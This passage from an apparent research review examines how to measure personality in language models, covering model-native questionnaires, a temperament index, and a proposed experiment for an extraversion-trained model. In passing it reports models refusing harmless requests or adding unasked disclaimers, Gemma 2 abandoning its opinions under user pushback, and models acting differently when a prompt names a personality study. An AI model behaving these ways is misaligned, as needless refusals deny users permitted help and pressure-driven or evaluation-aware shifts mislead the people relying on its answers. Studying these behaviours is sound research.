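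The cause of a behavior also matters when conditions change. GPT-OSS-120B conformed often when the prompt named the Asch experiment and never when it didn't. Either result would predict more trials of the same kind well and trials of the other kind very badly. A developer who knows that naming the experiment caused the conformity can tell which result to use for a given prompt.

The functional reply is therefore right that a tendency can be useful without being human. The controls are still necessary, because most of the six differences can also make a tendency look stable and general when it isn't.

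### Instruments built for models

If human traits fit models badly, researchers can start from the ways models differ. The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* began as 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five dimensions: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None had a clearly significant correlation with a Big Five trait.

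This largely answers the objection about structure. The five factors were almost the same in both halves of the data, and four of them hardly changed when any one developer's models were left out. The fifth, Verbosity, changed considerably when OpenAI's four models were left out.

The questions are still easy to recognize, and the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reversed items, so a habit of choosing high numbers could affect the scores. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. When the questionnaire measured a tendency through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (an average correlation of -.07).

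No evidence from human studies carries over to an instrument like this either, so its developers had to collect their own criterion, a set of human ratings. Those ratings were only moderately reliable, so even a perfect questionnaire would have reached correlations of just .55 to .78 with them. The observed average was .09, which is too low for noisy ratings to explain.

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) relies mainly on behavior instead. Its Model Temperament Index scores models on reactivity (how much their answers vary with the setting), compliance, sociality and resilience under stress. To measure compliance, Jeong first checks that a model can follow an instruction. The model then gives an opinion, for example on remote work, and a user pushes back five times, starting with polite disagreement and ending with a challenge to its competence. Gemma 2 changed its position in every scenario and Qwen3 in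 none.

Separating ability from tendency is a clear advantage over a questionnaire. But Jeong tested only ten small models, and used only nine of them to reach the main conclusion, that the four dimensions are largely independent. Two kinds of compliance, following format rules and giving way on opinions, had a correlation of .002. With nine models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -.66 to .67, so the two could be strongly related, either positively or negatively.

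The scoring is also crude. Jeong measures sociality partly by asking a model for ways to shorten a project, with and without the information that "the team is exhausted and morale is low", and counts how many more social words it uses when given that information. The word list includes "team" and "morale", so a model can raise its score by repeating the prompt. The comparison with other behavior consists of short descriptions of how four of the models played games, which Jeong matched to the models' profiles after seeing both.

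Instruments made for models therefore avoid the problem of borrowed traits, but they still need the controls for response habits, recognition and related models. They are better for describing how existing assistants differ, but a developer who has trained a model to be extraverted still needs a test of extraversion.

### A test for an extraversion-trained model

Suppose a developer has written training text to make a model extraverted and wants to know whether the model will act that way at work. The test needs six kinds of training, each with the same amount of text:

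- extraverted text;
- introverted replies to the same messages;
- neutral assistant text;
- lively text about subjects such as recipes and repairs, in which nobody seeks company;
- agreeable text;
- conscientious text.

Comparison with the lively version distinguishes an extraverted style from extraverted choices. The agreeable and conscientious versions show whether training can change results on the tasks for those traits. Without them, finding no change in conscientiousness after extraversion training might only mean that the conscientiousness task was insensitive to training.

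Training each of three starting models four times for every kind gives 12 copies of each kind, or 72 in total. If the standard deviation among copies with the same training is 10 percentage points, 12 copies of each kind give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two kinds.

The developer keeps three behaviors out of the training text to use as test tasks: messaging a colleague when the notes are already complete, starting a new topic in a group chat, and volunteering to lead a meeting. Each task has 100 versions set in invented workplaces. The sociable option comes first in half of them, and the number of steps it requires varies. The prompts don't mention personality, and every task starts in a new conversation, so a questionnaire can't prime the choices.

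The developer selects the tasks by first trying them on people, as Yang and colleagues did, then confirms the selection on new participants. The comparison tasks are a filing task, which measures conscientiousness, and a money-sharing task, which measures agreeableness. Extraversion has almost no relation to sharing in people, so extraversion training shouldn't change sharing much.

The developer measures all three traits by three methods: a balanced questionnaire, ratings by several people who read the copies' conversations, and choices in the tasks. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod matrix. It tests whether measures of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of different traits can be distinguished (divergent validity), two requirements that Sühr and colleagues explain.

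The table gives invented results that would be evidence of a trained trait. Each number is the average for the extraverted copies minus the average for the neutral ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trait measured | Questionnaire | People's ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +28 | +20 | +14 |
| Agreeableness | +3 | +7 | +1 |
| Conscientiousness | +1 | +2 | 0 |

Extraversion rises by every method, and the choices for the other traits hardly change. Small changes in those traits are acceptable, since the traits overlap somewhat in people. In Yang and colleagues' sample, self-reported extraversion correlated .39 with conscientiousness and -.44 with neuroticism. The 7-point rise in rated agreeableness could be a halo effect, because the choices don't show a similar rise.

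The case for a trait also requires the introverted copies to score below the neutral ones, and the gain in choices to appear in all three held-out tasks and all three starting models. Other patterns would count against it:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and ratings rise, but choices don't | A new self-description and style |
| Lively copies gain as much in choices as extraverted ones | The style of the training text |
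| Extraverted and introverted copies move the same way | A side effect of fine-tuning |
| Choices rise equally for all three traits | A general eagerness to do more |
| Only one of the three held-out tasks changes | A single habit |
| Choices change only when the prompt mentions a personality study | Playing the expected part |
| The sociable option gains only when it comes first | A response habit |

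The last step, forecasting, tests the functional reply directly. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only the descriptions of seven economic tasks. It fitted a statistical model to the language models' choices under some descriptions and used it to predict their choices under others.

The developer can do the same with the invented workplaces, then test a harder prediction. Among the extraverted copies alone, those that message colleagues most should also start the most topics and volunteer most often. With only 12 copies, the developer could detect only a very strong relationship and would need more copies to settle the question. A simpler test includes all the extraverted and neutral copies. Knowing which training a copy received should improve predictions of its choices in a workplace and a task that the developer didn't use to fit the model. If it doesn't,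 the help desk can't use the label "extraverted" to predict what a copy will do.
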